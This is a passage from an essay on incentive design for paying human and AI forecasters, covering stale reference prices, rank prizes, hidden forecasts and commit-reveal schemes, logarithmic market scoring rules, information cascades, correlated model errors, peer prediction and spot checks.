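An agent can exploit a stale reference price as easily here as under the V-shaped rule. On 3,175 of ForecastBench's market questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the ten-day-old price in the prompt and 0.0767 for the price at the deadline. An agent that looked up the newer price would earn about 76 cents a question, or about $15 if the payment were twenty times larger. ForecastBench therefore scores models that have tools against the deadline price.

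If the reference is the market price at the deadline, a forecaster who finishes early may be paid less, because the price may come to reflect the same information in the meantime. Using the price at the moment of submission avoids this but brings back the incentive to move the price before submitting. Averaging the price over the preceding few hours would make moving it more expensive.

A buyer that pays for improvement day by day must fix the weight of each day in advance. Sempere and Lawsen found that some platforms averaged scores only over the days before a question resolved, so the early days counted for more if the event happened soon. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster scored this way gets the best expected score by reporting 74% at the start. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't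 remove this incentive, because the error is in the weights.

### Prizes for rank

When a prize goes only to the top scorer and everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the consensus score doesn't change the ranking, because the same amount comes off every total. A forecaster has to beat the other entrants to win, and one whose answers resemble theirs seldom does.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind each of five numerical questions and competed against a field of 30 for three prizes. The forecaster won a prize 13.46% of the time when it reported honestly, 16.2% when it distorted its forecast on one question, and 17.3% when it distorted its forecasts on two.

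The effect was stronger in a simulation with ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50% reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even the unskilled group, whose wild errors occasionally raised their scores.

Adding questions helps because luck averages out, but it only partly solves the problem. With 30 questions and 100 participants, a perfect forecaster had about a 10% chance of reaching the top five, while some slightly inaccurate ones had about 15%. Sempere and Lawsen propose a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If the number of tickets hardly varies with the score, forecasters may as well copy the crowd, and if it rises too steeply, the incentive to gamble returns. Paying each forecaster according to its own score avoids the problem,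 but then the buyer can't set the total cost in advance.

### Hiding forecasts

A buyer could also try to prevent copying rather than make it worthless. After discovering what a copying bot could win, Metaculus began hiding the crowd's median for the first part of each question. A bot could still answer 50% during that period and copy the median afterwards. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20–30% of the time a question was open would have kept such a bot in the bottom half of the field. It didn't hide the median throughout because it also wants to publish useful forecasts. In a 2024 bot tournament, though, Metaculus hid the median for all 24 hours that each question was open.

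Hiding the consensus forecast works only if it exists nowhere else. An agent that can search the web may find a market price on the same event or a news story quoting one, and an outside operator can ignore any block on the main market sites. Hiding the price also withholds useful evidence from honest forecasters, such as the AIA Forecaster, which was more accurate when it had the price. A buyer who pays only for improvement on the consensus can show it to everyone.

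The subtraction doesn't stop agents from copying each other, however. An agent that copies a competitor who beats the market earns as much as the competitor without doing the work. To prevent this, Foresight Arena has each agent submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts before the deadline, which commits the agent to them without disclosing them. After the deadline, the agent reveals its forecasts, and the system checks that they match the fingerprint.

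Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for computing services, uses a similar system for the people who judge quality. These "validators" score the work of "miners", who supply the services, and earn more when their scores agree with other validators' scores. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that many large validators submitted the stake-weighted median of everyone else's published scores. They matched the consensus better than any single honest validator and earned more per token staked, without evaluating any work themselves.

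Bittensor's remedy is to encrypt the scores and publish them later. This is the default for new markets, according to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*. The delay is about 72 minutes at the settings shown there, and a market's owner can make it up to 100 times longer, or about five days. A copier then has only old scores. Bittensor concedes that if the miners' ranking hardly changes during the delay, old scores are good enough and nothing can prevent copying.

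On Dominus's 3,175 questions, copying a ten-day-old price lost only about 4% of the current price's advantage over always answering 50%. A delay of an hour or a day would therefore do little to discourage copying on most questions about elections or legislation, which move slowly, though it might work for share prices.

Keeping reports secret also stops forecasters from building on each other's work. If ten of them read the same committee transcript and each moves from 0.7 to 0.9, the buyer pays ten times for one discovery. To pay only once, the buyer would have to subtract the previous forecaster's score instead of the original consensus's score, as market scoring rules do. That requires each forecaster to see the earlier reports.

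## Using a market when traders can wait for each other

In a market scoring rule, forecasters report in public, one after another, and each is paid only for improving on the report before it. The first to report a discovery collects the reward, and others who found the same thing have nothing left to correct.

The drawback of a market is that everyone sees what the others have found, so a forecaster may do better by waiting or by leaving the research to someone else.

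### How the market pays

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives the most widely used version. A trader who changes the market's probability receives

payment = b × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that actually occurs. The number b is the market's liquidity, which determines how much money a trader must risk to move the price by a given amount.

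If b = $100 and the price is 0.5, a trader who moves the price to 0.8 earns 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = $47.0 if the event happens and loses $91.6 if it doesn't, because 100 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = −91.6. If the trader believes the probability is 0.8, the expected profit is 0.8 × $47.0 − 0.2 × $91.6 = $19.3. The trader can't change the old probability, so, as usual with the logarithmic score, moving the price to exactly what the trader believes maximizes expected profit. The table adds a follower, who agrees with the new price, and a third trader, who has found more evidence.

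| Trade | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected by a trader who believes the new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | $47.0 | −$91.6 | $19.3 |
| Leaves the price at 0.8 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Moves the price from 0.8 to 0.9 | $11.8 | −$69.3 | $3.7 |
| All three together | $58.8 | −$160.9 | |

Traders usually see this as buying contracts. To move the price from 0.5 to 0.8, the first trader buys 138.6 contracts that pay $1 each if the event happens. The price rises with every purchase, and the trader pays $91.60 in total, an average of 66 cents a contract. Because the trader pays in advance, nobody has to collect its losses afterwards.

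The sponsor, here the buyer of the forecast, pays the winners and keeps what the losers paid. When these payments are added up, the middle terms cancel, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade. From a starting price of 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.3, which happens if traders push the price all the way to the right answer. From a starting price of 0.7, it can lose at most $35.7 if the event happens and $120.4 if it doesn't. Their probability-weighted average is $61.1. Hanson shows that this maximum expected cost is always b times the entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) of the starting forecast.

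In the running example, research moves the belief from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5. With b = $100, that research earns $10.18 on average. To make research that costs $40 worthwhile, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $393. The sponsor would then expect to pay $40, the same as if it subtracted the consensus's score, but would have to set aside $473 for the worst case. A trader who moved the price to 0.9 could lose $432.

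The sponsor should start the market at the current consensus, since the first trader will profit from any difference. A wrong starting price costs the sponsor fairly little. If the sponsor starts at 0.7 when the price elsewhere is 0.75, the first trader to notice expects to make 62 cents with b = $100, and that trade closes the gap, so nobody else can profit from it.

### Why someone has to be paid to look

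An ordinary market has no sponsor, so a trader who pays for information has to recover the cost from other traders. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) points out a paradox: if prices reflected everything anyone could find out, a trader who paid for research would earn nothing from it, because everyone else could learn the result from the price for free. Nobody would then do the research, so prices could not reflect what it would have found.

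The solution is a market whose price stays slightly wrong. Random buying and selling partly disguises informed traders' orders, so the price reveals only some of what they know, and they profit from the rest. A market scoring rule replaces that profit with payments from the sponsor, but it still can't make traders look for information that would earn them less than it costs to get.

Economists have also studied how people follow one another when there is no market price. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can end up ignoring their own information. An information cascade begins when the evidence from earlier choices outweighs anything the next person could know privately.

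Suppose forecasters take turns predicting an event that starts at 50%, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Each announces only "yes" or "no". The first follows its clue. If the second has a clue that disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume it follows its own. But if the first two both say "yes", a third forecaster with a "no" clue has two clues against one, so it says "yes" too. Because it would say "yes" with either clue, its announcement adds no information. The fourth is then in the same position, and everyone from then on says "yes".

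The first two forecasters are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, their clues cancel out and the process starts again. The line therefore settles on the wrong answer in 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or about 15.5%, of cases. A thousand forecasters in such a line do only slightly better than five who pool their clues and take a majority vote.

Reporting probabilities stops this kind of cascade. After two "yes" clues, the forecast is 84.5%. A third forecaster with a "no" clue would lower the forecast to 70%, which reveals the clue. Under the logarithmic rule, that forecaster would expect to earn $6.61 for this change.

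When clues cost money, something similar comes back. With b = $100, an unread clue is worth the following amounts.

| Price before the trade | Expected payment from reading one more clue |
|---|---|
| 50% | $8.23 |
| 70% | $6.94 |
| 84.5% | $4.37 |

If reading a clue costs $5, the first two forecasters will each read one, but once they agree, the third will not. The price then stops at 84.5% or 15.5%, however many forecasters are still waiting. It is still calibrated, because events priced at 84.5% happen 84.5% of the time. A sponsor who wants the next clue read has to raise b to about $114.

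### Rushing and waiting

Each clue in that example loses value as others are revealed, so a trader who has one should use it quickly. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call such pieces of information substitutes. Their example is a barometer and a cloudy sky, each of which is less useful for predicting rain once the other is known. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither alone helps much in predicting rain, but rain is likely when they are close together.

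Suppose Alice can trade first, Bob second and Alice again at the end. Bob has only one chance to trade, so he'll move the price to his honest belief. Their combined expected earnings depend only on what they know between them, so Alice does best by leaving Bob as little as possible. When each has a clue that is right 70% of the time, Alice should trade on hers at once, because she then expects to earn $8.23, compared with $6.94 if she waits until after Bob.

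Chen and Waggoner prove this for any number of traders and any trading order. If the traders' information consists of substitutes, everyone reveals what they know at essentially the first opportunity in every equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no trader could improve on alone. If it consists of complements, everyone holds back as long as possible. The definitions are demanding because a trader can also reveal part of a clue or a blurred version of it, and the value of these partial disclosures must also fall for substitutes or rise for complements. If information does not meet the definition of substitutes, immediate revelation breaks down under at least one trading order.

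The standard example of complements uses two fair coins. Alice sees the first, Bob sees the second, and the event happens if exactly one coin shows heads. Computer scientists call this XOR, for "exclusive or". Seeing one coin leaves the probability at 50%, but seeing both reveals whether the event happens. With b = $100, knowing both coins is worth $69.3. If Alice told everyone what her coin showed, Bob would collect the whole amount.

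Strictly, the theorem about delay doesn't cover this case, because it requires honest prices to reveal what traders know, and here both honest prices are 50% whatever the coins show. The waiting becomes visible if we change the coins slightly, so that each lands heads 60% of the time and the event starts at 48%. Alice's honest price is then 40% if she sees heads and 60% if she sees tails, so trading on it reveals her coin.

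| What Alice does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Trades on her coin before Bob | $1.9 | $67.3 |
| Leaves the price alone and trades after Bob | $67.3 | $1.9 |

If Bob could also wait, each trader would want to trade last. A buyer who needed the forecast a week before the deadline might get nothing useful.

The scoring rule can also turn one kind of information into the other. In *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021) consider an event with a 2% chance and a series of independent reports that are each right 80% of the time, and find that the third report is worth the most under a quadratic rule. On the $100 Brier scale, the first four would earn about 8, 21, 31 and 26 cents. The Brier rule pays for the square of the movement, and one favourable report raises the forecast only from 2% to 7.5%, while a third in a row raises it from 25% to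 57%. This gives someone who expects to be first a reason to wait.

The logarithmic rule removes that reason to wait. With b = $100, the first three reports would earn about $1.62, $1.53 and $1.34, so the first trader earns the most. A sponsor asking about rare events who wants early answers should probably choose it for that reason alone. It doesn't help in the two-coin example, though, and Chen and Waggoner show that changing the scoring rule can't turn every set of signals into substitutes.

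Splitting up the question can work where a new scoring rule doesn't. If the truth about each coin will eventually be published, the sponsor can open a market on all four combinations of the two coins. Alice can then bet on her coin and Bob on his, and each earns $69.3 without waiting for the other. With fair coins, the sponsor's cost doubles to $138.6. Hanson proves that a combined market never has a higher maximum expected cost than separate markets on its parts with the same b. The logarithmic rule is the only one under which a bet on one event, conditional on a second, leaves the probability of the second unchanged. A specialist who knows how a bill would affect prices can therefore trade on that without changing the market's estimate of whether the bill will pass.

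### Agreement that hides information

The two fair coins also show that agreement can be worthless. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) uses them as its example of a false consensus. Alice and Bob both announce 50%, so neither has a reason to change, although they could work out the answer by talking. An onlooker can't tell this case from one where there is nothing to know.

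Kong and Schoenebeck show that agreement means everyone's information is in the price if the traders' clues are independent given the outcome. The 70% clues meet this condition, since they are correlated only because each tends to match the outcome. Kong and Schoenebeck's argument starts from their finding that, under the logarithmic rule, the expected payment for revealing information equals the uncertainty it removes, given what is already public. When clues are independent in this way, all the unrevealed information together is never worth more than the sum of what each piece is worth alone.

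For example, if b = $100 and none of ten traders could expect to earn more than $1 by revealing everything it knows, a sponsor can conclude that all their unrevealed information together would earn at most $10. This reasoning fails for the fair coins, where each trader expects to earn nothing alone but the two together could earn $69.3.

The independence condition is hard to check for AI forecasters, and may often be false. One agent may have found the text of an amendment while another has counted the votes, and neither fact changes the forecast much until someone combines them. A buyer could run another agent that reads everyone's evidence and see whether its forecast differs from the agreed price. The other agents would have to be paid for sharing their evidence, since under the basic rule the profit from it would go to someone else.

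### When traders must pay for their information

Most of these results assume that traders already have their information. If they have to buy it, a market that pays only the first to report may get too much research instead of too little.

Schoenebeck and colleagues give the example of courtsiders, people paid to sit at tennis matches and send the score to gamblers a few seconds before the broadcast. Everyone else learns the score moments later, so the effort is almost entirely wasted. Another example is the 827-mile fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, which cost $300 million and shortened a message's round trip from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds.

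In their simplest model, an answer is worth 1 to the buyer, who pays 1 to whoever finds it first. Put the prize at $100 and let every dollar of research buy a 3% chance of finding the answer, up to certainty at $33.33. A single forecaster would spend $33.33 and leave a gain of $66.67. With three, each spends $33.33 for a one-in-three chance of the prize, so they spend $100 between them to find something worth $100. Adding more forecasters doesn't help, because they keep spending until the expected profit is gone. (Schoenebeck and colleagues say that the whole gain disappears with two or more forecasters. At these numbers, two would still leave $33.33.)

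They propose two remedies that don't require the buyer to know what research costs or how reliable it is. When a decision has a fixed date, the buyer collects all the reports in one batch and pays so that every honest forecaster has the same expected reward, which removes the benefit of being first. When information loses value over time, the buyer pays each forecaster for what its report added to that declining value. Both schemes lead to honest reports and the best total amount of research in their model, where the forecasters are identical and their clues are independent given the outcome.

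They also mention that admitting fewer forecasters can increase the gain. That may be the easiest fix for a buyer who hires AI operators. The buyer could give each operator a different part of the research, or auction the job to one of them.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, are more optimistic about cheap information. In their model, traders can buy a signal before every trade in a market scoring rule that never closes. Together the traders know enough to work out the truth, but their prices may not reveal it, as with the two coins. A trader can solve this by buying the missing information. Once signals are cheap enough, the price of any contract that pays a different amount in every state of the world ends up at its true value, whoever is trading and whatever they knew at the start.

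A small fall in the cost of research can turn a contract whose price might get stuck into one whose price always reaches the truth. A poll that averages the traders' opinions after they have bought their signals improves only gradually as research gets cheaper. Galanis and Mikhalishchev therefore conclude that cheaper information makes markets more useful.

Yes-or-no contracts rarely pay a different amount in every state. The two-coin contract pays nothing in two of the four states and the full amount in the other two, and prices with that pattern can get stuck at any cost above zero. This happens when traders are almost certain from the start. Seeing the other coin is worth $69.3 at a price of 50%, but only about $1.44 if everyone begins at 0.2%, and less at lower prices. A price stuck that low will be nearly right most of the time, but a buyer worried about a rare disaster could miss the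 warning.

### What AI traders do to prices

AI makes analysis easier, but this may not affect markets as one would hope. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) compares an investor who visits a supplier and finds that orders are unexpectedly strong with one who uses AI to detect a pattern in published reports. Both investors' trades move the share price, but only the first investor adds a fact that nobody else could have looked up.

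If AI can already estimate sales well from public records, the visit to the supplier changes the forecast less, so investors trade less on what they learned there. In Shimao's main calculation, the precision with which prices reveal private news falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrives, and to 2.07 once all investors have retrained their models on the new prices. Prices also become more useful to people with weaker tools, who can infer the results of the AI's analysis from them.

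Shimao then trained neural networks to trade in a simulated market. As more of the traders adopted the stronger model, seeing the price became 12.4% more valuable to an observer with a weak model and 6.8% less valuable to one with a strong model. The benefit of upgrading from the weak model to the strong one fell by 44%. This is Grossman and Stiglitz's problem with computation in place of research, since traders have less reason to pay for analysis that the price already reflects. The experiment used only three training runs for each setting, so I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

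A small test with real language models had a similar result. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol identical financial data on 50 company-quarters and varied only a private estimate of the next earnings figure. When the data included past returns, the newer model adjusted its forecast about 6% less in response to that estimate. A buyer who pays for fresh evidence might see less of it in a better model's forecasts.

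In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) look at how the market should pay directly for evidence. They simulated markets on whether various datasets would be released within 12 days, with prices set by Hanson's rule. A monitor collected news for the traders and for the people who settled the contracts. When the monitor earned a fee for every report, it also posted reports that repeated old news, and reviewers had to spend time on them. The number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market of up to 60 contracts. Chen and colleagues admit that this result is largely built into the model, but it is a useful warning for buyers considering paying for search results by the page.

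Chen and colleagues also had two Claude models, Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5, read the simulated news and give probabilities. A program then traded on those probabilities. When the monitor was paid only for new evidence, Sonnet's clients earned 12.5 units more than Haiku's and came out ahead in all six simulated markets. When the monitor was paid per report, the gap was 2.9, with a margin of error of 3.9. Both models' forecasts were almost as accurate with repeated stories as without them, so being misled by repeats doesn't seem to explain the smaller gap. The paper doesn't identify the cause.

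The simulation also tested batch clearing, which collects the orders from each period and fills them all at one price, so trading faster within a period gives no advantage. When traders followed simple formulas, slow traders went from an average loss of 3.4 to an average gain of 9.2 under batch clearing. With Claude's forecasts, prices still improved, but slow traders did slightly worse than under continuous trading. Claude's more moderate forecasts had already left the fast agents with less of a head start. None of the six language-model markets involved real money, and Chen and colleagues describe them as a pilot.

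### Profit as a measure of accuracy

Under Hanson's rule, a trader who moves the price to its forecast earns exactly the improvement in the score. The largest prediction markets, including Kalshi and Polymarket, instead match buyers' and sellers' orders and let traders choose how much to bet. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that in such markets, more accurate forecasts don't necessarily earn more. On an earlier leaderboard that turned AI forecasts into trades, every agent lost money, although several scored better than the market.

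A forecast can also be worse than the market price and still be profitable to trade on. In one of their examples, the price is 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and a forecaster says 0.9. Anyone who buys a contract at 50 cents because of that forecast makes 10 cents on average. But under Hanson's rule with b = $100, a forecaster who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.9 would lose $29.1 on average.

Gu and colleagues recommend a "proper" bet, which for the Brier score means buying contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. Before trading costs, the profit equals the improvement in the score plus a bonus for disagreeing. The bet makes money whenever the weight w, which measures how much of each disagreement a buyer should accept, is above zero, but the forecast is more accurate than the price only if w is above one half. A forecaster like the AIA Forecaster, with a weight of 0.33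 on actively traded markets, could in principle make money there while being less accurate than the price. In simulated trades that ignored the effect of bets on prices, one version of GPT-5.5 returned 16.8% despite a worse score than the market's.

They also tried the method with real money. An agent using Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%. The result shows that an AI agent can trade for a month with real fees and thin markets without running out of money, but the sum was tiny, a few trades produced much of the profit, and one of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm. For a buyer looking for evidence of research, the scores are a better guide than trading profits, which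 deserve some suspicion.

### Why many AI traders may count as few

A crowd is accurate when its members' mistakes cancel out. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models and cites two earlier studies that found more correlated errors among more capable models.

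In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models would never raise that above 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and the limit is 5.

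These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so part of the correlation comes from the outcome itself. Two forecasters who always reported the true probability would have a correlation of 1 without making any mistakes. The models were also old and had no access to search. Even so, all three gave "yes" too high a probability on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove this shared error.

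If people copied these models, the human crowd would make the same errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but no more than one would expect from both moving towards the truth. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

A more direct test is whether adding another model improves the average. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried this with five models on 113 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. They tested every way of dividing five forecasts per question among the models, with at most three from each. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

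The researchers then removed each model in turn and looked for the best replacement. They scored the results on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6 points. Removing Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two gave such similar answers that either could replace the other. The differences are reported without margins of error, so their order is more trustworthy than their sizes.

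Aitchison and colleagues work for Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, and can run any model they like. A buyer in the same position may not need a market. Chen and colleagues concede that simple averaging is likely to be better when forecasts are cheap and the forecasters cooperative. A market is more useful when outside operators have information that they won't share unless they are paid.

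In a market scoring rule, a second model that repeats the first earns nothing, so operators have a reason to look for information others haven't used. But similar models may mistake each other's trades for new evidence. Suppose three copies of a model read the same document, which justifies moving the forecast from 50% to 70%. If each treats the price as independent of its own reading, the first moves it to 70%, the second to 84.5% and the third to 92.7%. With b = $100, the second loses $6.6 on average and the third $16.1. A trader who realised that all three had read the same document could expect to earn $22.7 by moving the price back to 70%.

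## Paying by comparison when no outcome will be known

Every payment described so far, including the market's, depends on an outcome, but some questions never produce one. If a government asks what two policies would do and adopts one of them, nobody will observe the effect of the other. Other outcomes arrive too late. At 5% interest, $100 due in thirty years is worth $23 today, and an operator may doubt that the buyer will still exist to pay it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds the case of a global catastrophe, after which experts would have little use for a payment.

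The buyer can still compare forecasters with one another. Economists and computer scientists call this peer prediction, and have studied it mainly for product reviews, peer grading and data labelling. In most of their methods, participants give a verdict rather than a probability, so the examples here use two AI graders who label items "sound" or "flawed", such as the arguments behind a set of forecasts for 2060.

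### Why paying for agreement rewards copying

Suppose 90% of the items are sound, and a grader who reads an item carefully judges it correctly 90% of the time. Two careful graders agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Two graders who always answer "sound" agree on all of them without reading any, so a buyer who pays for agreement pays them more.

Paying for agreement also discourages the reports a buyer most needs. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the starting point for most later work, gives the example of an eBay customer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller. The next customer will probably have a good experience, so a customer paid for agreeing with the next one would keep quiet. In the grading example, a careful grader who finds a flaw is right only half the time, because false alarms on the many sound items are as common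 as real discoveries. It expects the other grader to say "sound" half the time, so it gains nothing by reporting the flaw. If 95% of the items were sound, it would expect the other grader to say "sound" 64% of the time and would earn more by hiding the flaw.

Miller and colleagues propose treating each verdict as a forecast of the other grader's verdict. The buyer works out how likely the other grader is to say "sound" after each possible report, and applies a proper scoring rule to that probability. Here, a report of "sound" becomes a forecast of 89%, and a report of "flawed" becomes 50%. Under the $100 Brier payment, a grader who has found a flaw expects $75 for reporting it and about $60 for hiding it. As long as the other grader does the work and reports honestly, a grader expects to earn the most by reporting honestly too.

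This requires the buyer to know how common flaws are and how accurate the graders are. It also pays the graders more if both always say "sound" ($98.80 each per item) than if both work (an average of $87.50 each).

People do find such alternatives. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers on a fixed fee were more truthful. The fixed fee had an advantage because telling the truth took no effort in this game, but the experiment shows how easily repeated play can lead to collusion.

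### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the fact that graders usually judge many items. In the simplest version of their rule, a grader earns one point for agreeing with another grader on a shared item. The buyer then takes one of the grader's answers to a second item and one of the other grader's answers to a third, and subtracts a point if they match. On average,

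score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

| What the two graders do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always say "sound" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both say "sound" at random, 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| One works, the other always says "sound" | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Both work | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 |

The random graders agree exactly as often as the careful ones, so we can't tell them apart by agreement alone. But two careful graders' answers match more often when they grade the same item than when they grade different items. Each says "sound" on 82% of items, so their answers to different items match by chance 0.82² + 0.18² = 70.5% of the time.

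If a grader's accuracy is a and the share of sound items is s, two working graders each average 2(2a − 1)² × s(1 − s) points an item. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's printed formula leaves out the 2, which doesn't affect their conclusions.) If the work costs each grader $1 an item, and both accuracy and the share of sound items are 90%, the buyer must pay at least $8.68 a point. When 99% of items are sound, the average score falls to 0.013 and the price rises to $79 a point. Scores can be as low as −1, so a buyer who can't collect money from graders with negative scores has to add a point to every score. With 90% of items sound, this raises the expected bill for each grader from $1 to $9.68 an item.

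It is still an equilibrium for every grader to be lazy, but it now pays nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than honest work if graders can't distinguish the items before working on them. They also show that a few trusted graders, hidden among the others, can make the lazy equilibrium unstable, because a grader who starts to work earns something whenever the buyer compares it with a trusted one.

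They stress that any share of trusted graders, however small, is enough, but the buyer must be able to raise the price per point as the share falls. With a trusted grader in 5% of comparisons, a grader who worked while everyone else was lazy would average 0.0058 points, so the buyer would have to pay about $174 a point to cover $1 of work.

### When graders share a cheap clue

The subtraction works if graders can agree about a particular item only by examining it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) object in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that students can see an essay's length, formatting and grammar at a glance. Two AI graders might both notice how confident a text sounds. If they use the same base model, their first impressions may also match, and even models from different companies can make correlated errors.

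Suppose the clue is unrelated to quality but suggests "sound" for 90% of items. Two graders who repeat it always agree when they grade the same item and agree 82% of the time when they grade different items, so their average score is 0.18. That is over 50% more than they would earn by working. If the clue split the items evenly, they would earn 0.5. If one grader began to work while the other kept using the clue, the worker's average score would be zero.

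Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can prevent this if it uses only the graders' reports and needs no advance knowledge of the reports' statistical pattern. If such a rule pays well for careful verdicts, and an irrelevant feature of the items produces the same pattern of answers, the rule must pay equally well for reporting that feature. Every grader would then rather report the feature if it takes no effort to observe.

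For forecasters, the public consensus is this kind of clue. Two AI systems that copy the same published median for 2060 will agree on every question, and the subtraction won't remove their reward. A buyer who pays by comparison therefore has to keep the reference forecast secret, but the systems may still find the same substitute for it.

A trial of "reciprocal scoring" suggests that paying people by comparison with a hidden reference can work. As Lehmann describes it, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 online participants ten forecasting tasks and told some of them that they would earn most by predicting superforecasters' answers. These participants were significantly more accurate than those paid a flat fee and about as accurate as those paid on outcomes. They also consulted as many sources as the participants paid on outcomes. But the superforecasters were paid on outcomes too. Lehmann doubts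 that two groups of similar skill would do as well by predicting each other, and suspects that an expert would hold back a discovery the reference group was unlikely to have made.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind and finds little good evidence that they make people's reports more accurate, partly because most are too complicated to explain to participants. An AI grader trained on the resulting scores wouldn't need the explanation, but it might find the shared clue faster than people would.

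### Spot checks with and without comparison

In a spot check, the buyer pays the full cost of establishing the truth for a random sample of items. For an argument about 2060, the closest substitute for the truth might be a verdict from a trusted panel after several weeks' work. Gao and colleagues allow the trusted verdict to be noisy, as long as it is unbiased. A small chance of a check can be enough because, as Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still gives forecasters an incentive to be honest when the buyer applies it only some of the time.

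Gao and colleagues argue that when some items are spot-checked, paying a fixed fee for the rest can work better than paying by peer comparison, and the grading example shows why.

Suppose the buyer pays $100 a point and careful reading costs the grader $1.44 an item. On checked items, the buyer uses the same subtraction but compares the grader's answers with the truth. A grader who reads carefully then earns an average of $14.40 per checked item, while one who repeats the irrelevant clue averages nothing. If the buyer pays a fixed fee for the other items, checking 10% of all items is enough to cover the $1.44 cost of careful reading, whatever the other graders do.

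If the buyer replaces the fixed fee with peer comparison, an unchecked item pays $11.52 when everyone works and $18 when everyone repeats the clue. The buyer then has to check 38% of items for graders to earn as much when everyone works as when everyone repeats the clue. To persuade one grader to work while the others keep repeating the clue, the buyer has to check 60%.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer comparison never reduces the number of checks needed if sharing the clue would pay better than honesty even when work took no effort and nobody checked. They show the condition holds for every comparison method they examined, given a suitable clue. By contrast, Dasgupta and Ghosh had called random checks too wasteful at the scale required, but they omitted the formal argument.

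Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Gao and colleagues hold the payment for each check fixed, but a buyer who pays ten times as much per check needs only a tenth of the checks. They also add up payments item by item, whereas paying graders by rank can motivate the same effort for less money. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that lazy graders agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues accept that such agreement can be a serious problem in practice. For instance, people who label chatbot answers may judge how authoritative an answer sounds instead of whether it is true.

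"Spot Check Equivalence" proposes measuring a comparison method by the share of items a buyer would have to check to motivate graders equally well. Its main simulation had 50 graders and 500 items, with five graders per item and four possible labels. At a moderate level of effort, methods like Dasgupta and Ghosh's were equivalent to checking slightly less than 50% of the items, and simple agreement was equivalent to checking more than 60%. All the methods did much worse when graders put in little effort, because their noisy answers gave the buyer little to compare against.

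These figures are too optimistic for AI graders with a common base model. The simulated graders guessed independently when they didn't work, so they had no easy clue in common. They also reported honestly, which is probably why simple agreement did so well. Real graders could defeat it by always saying "sound".

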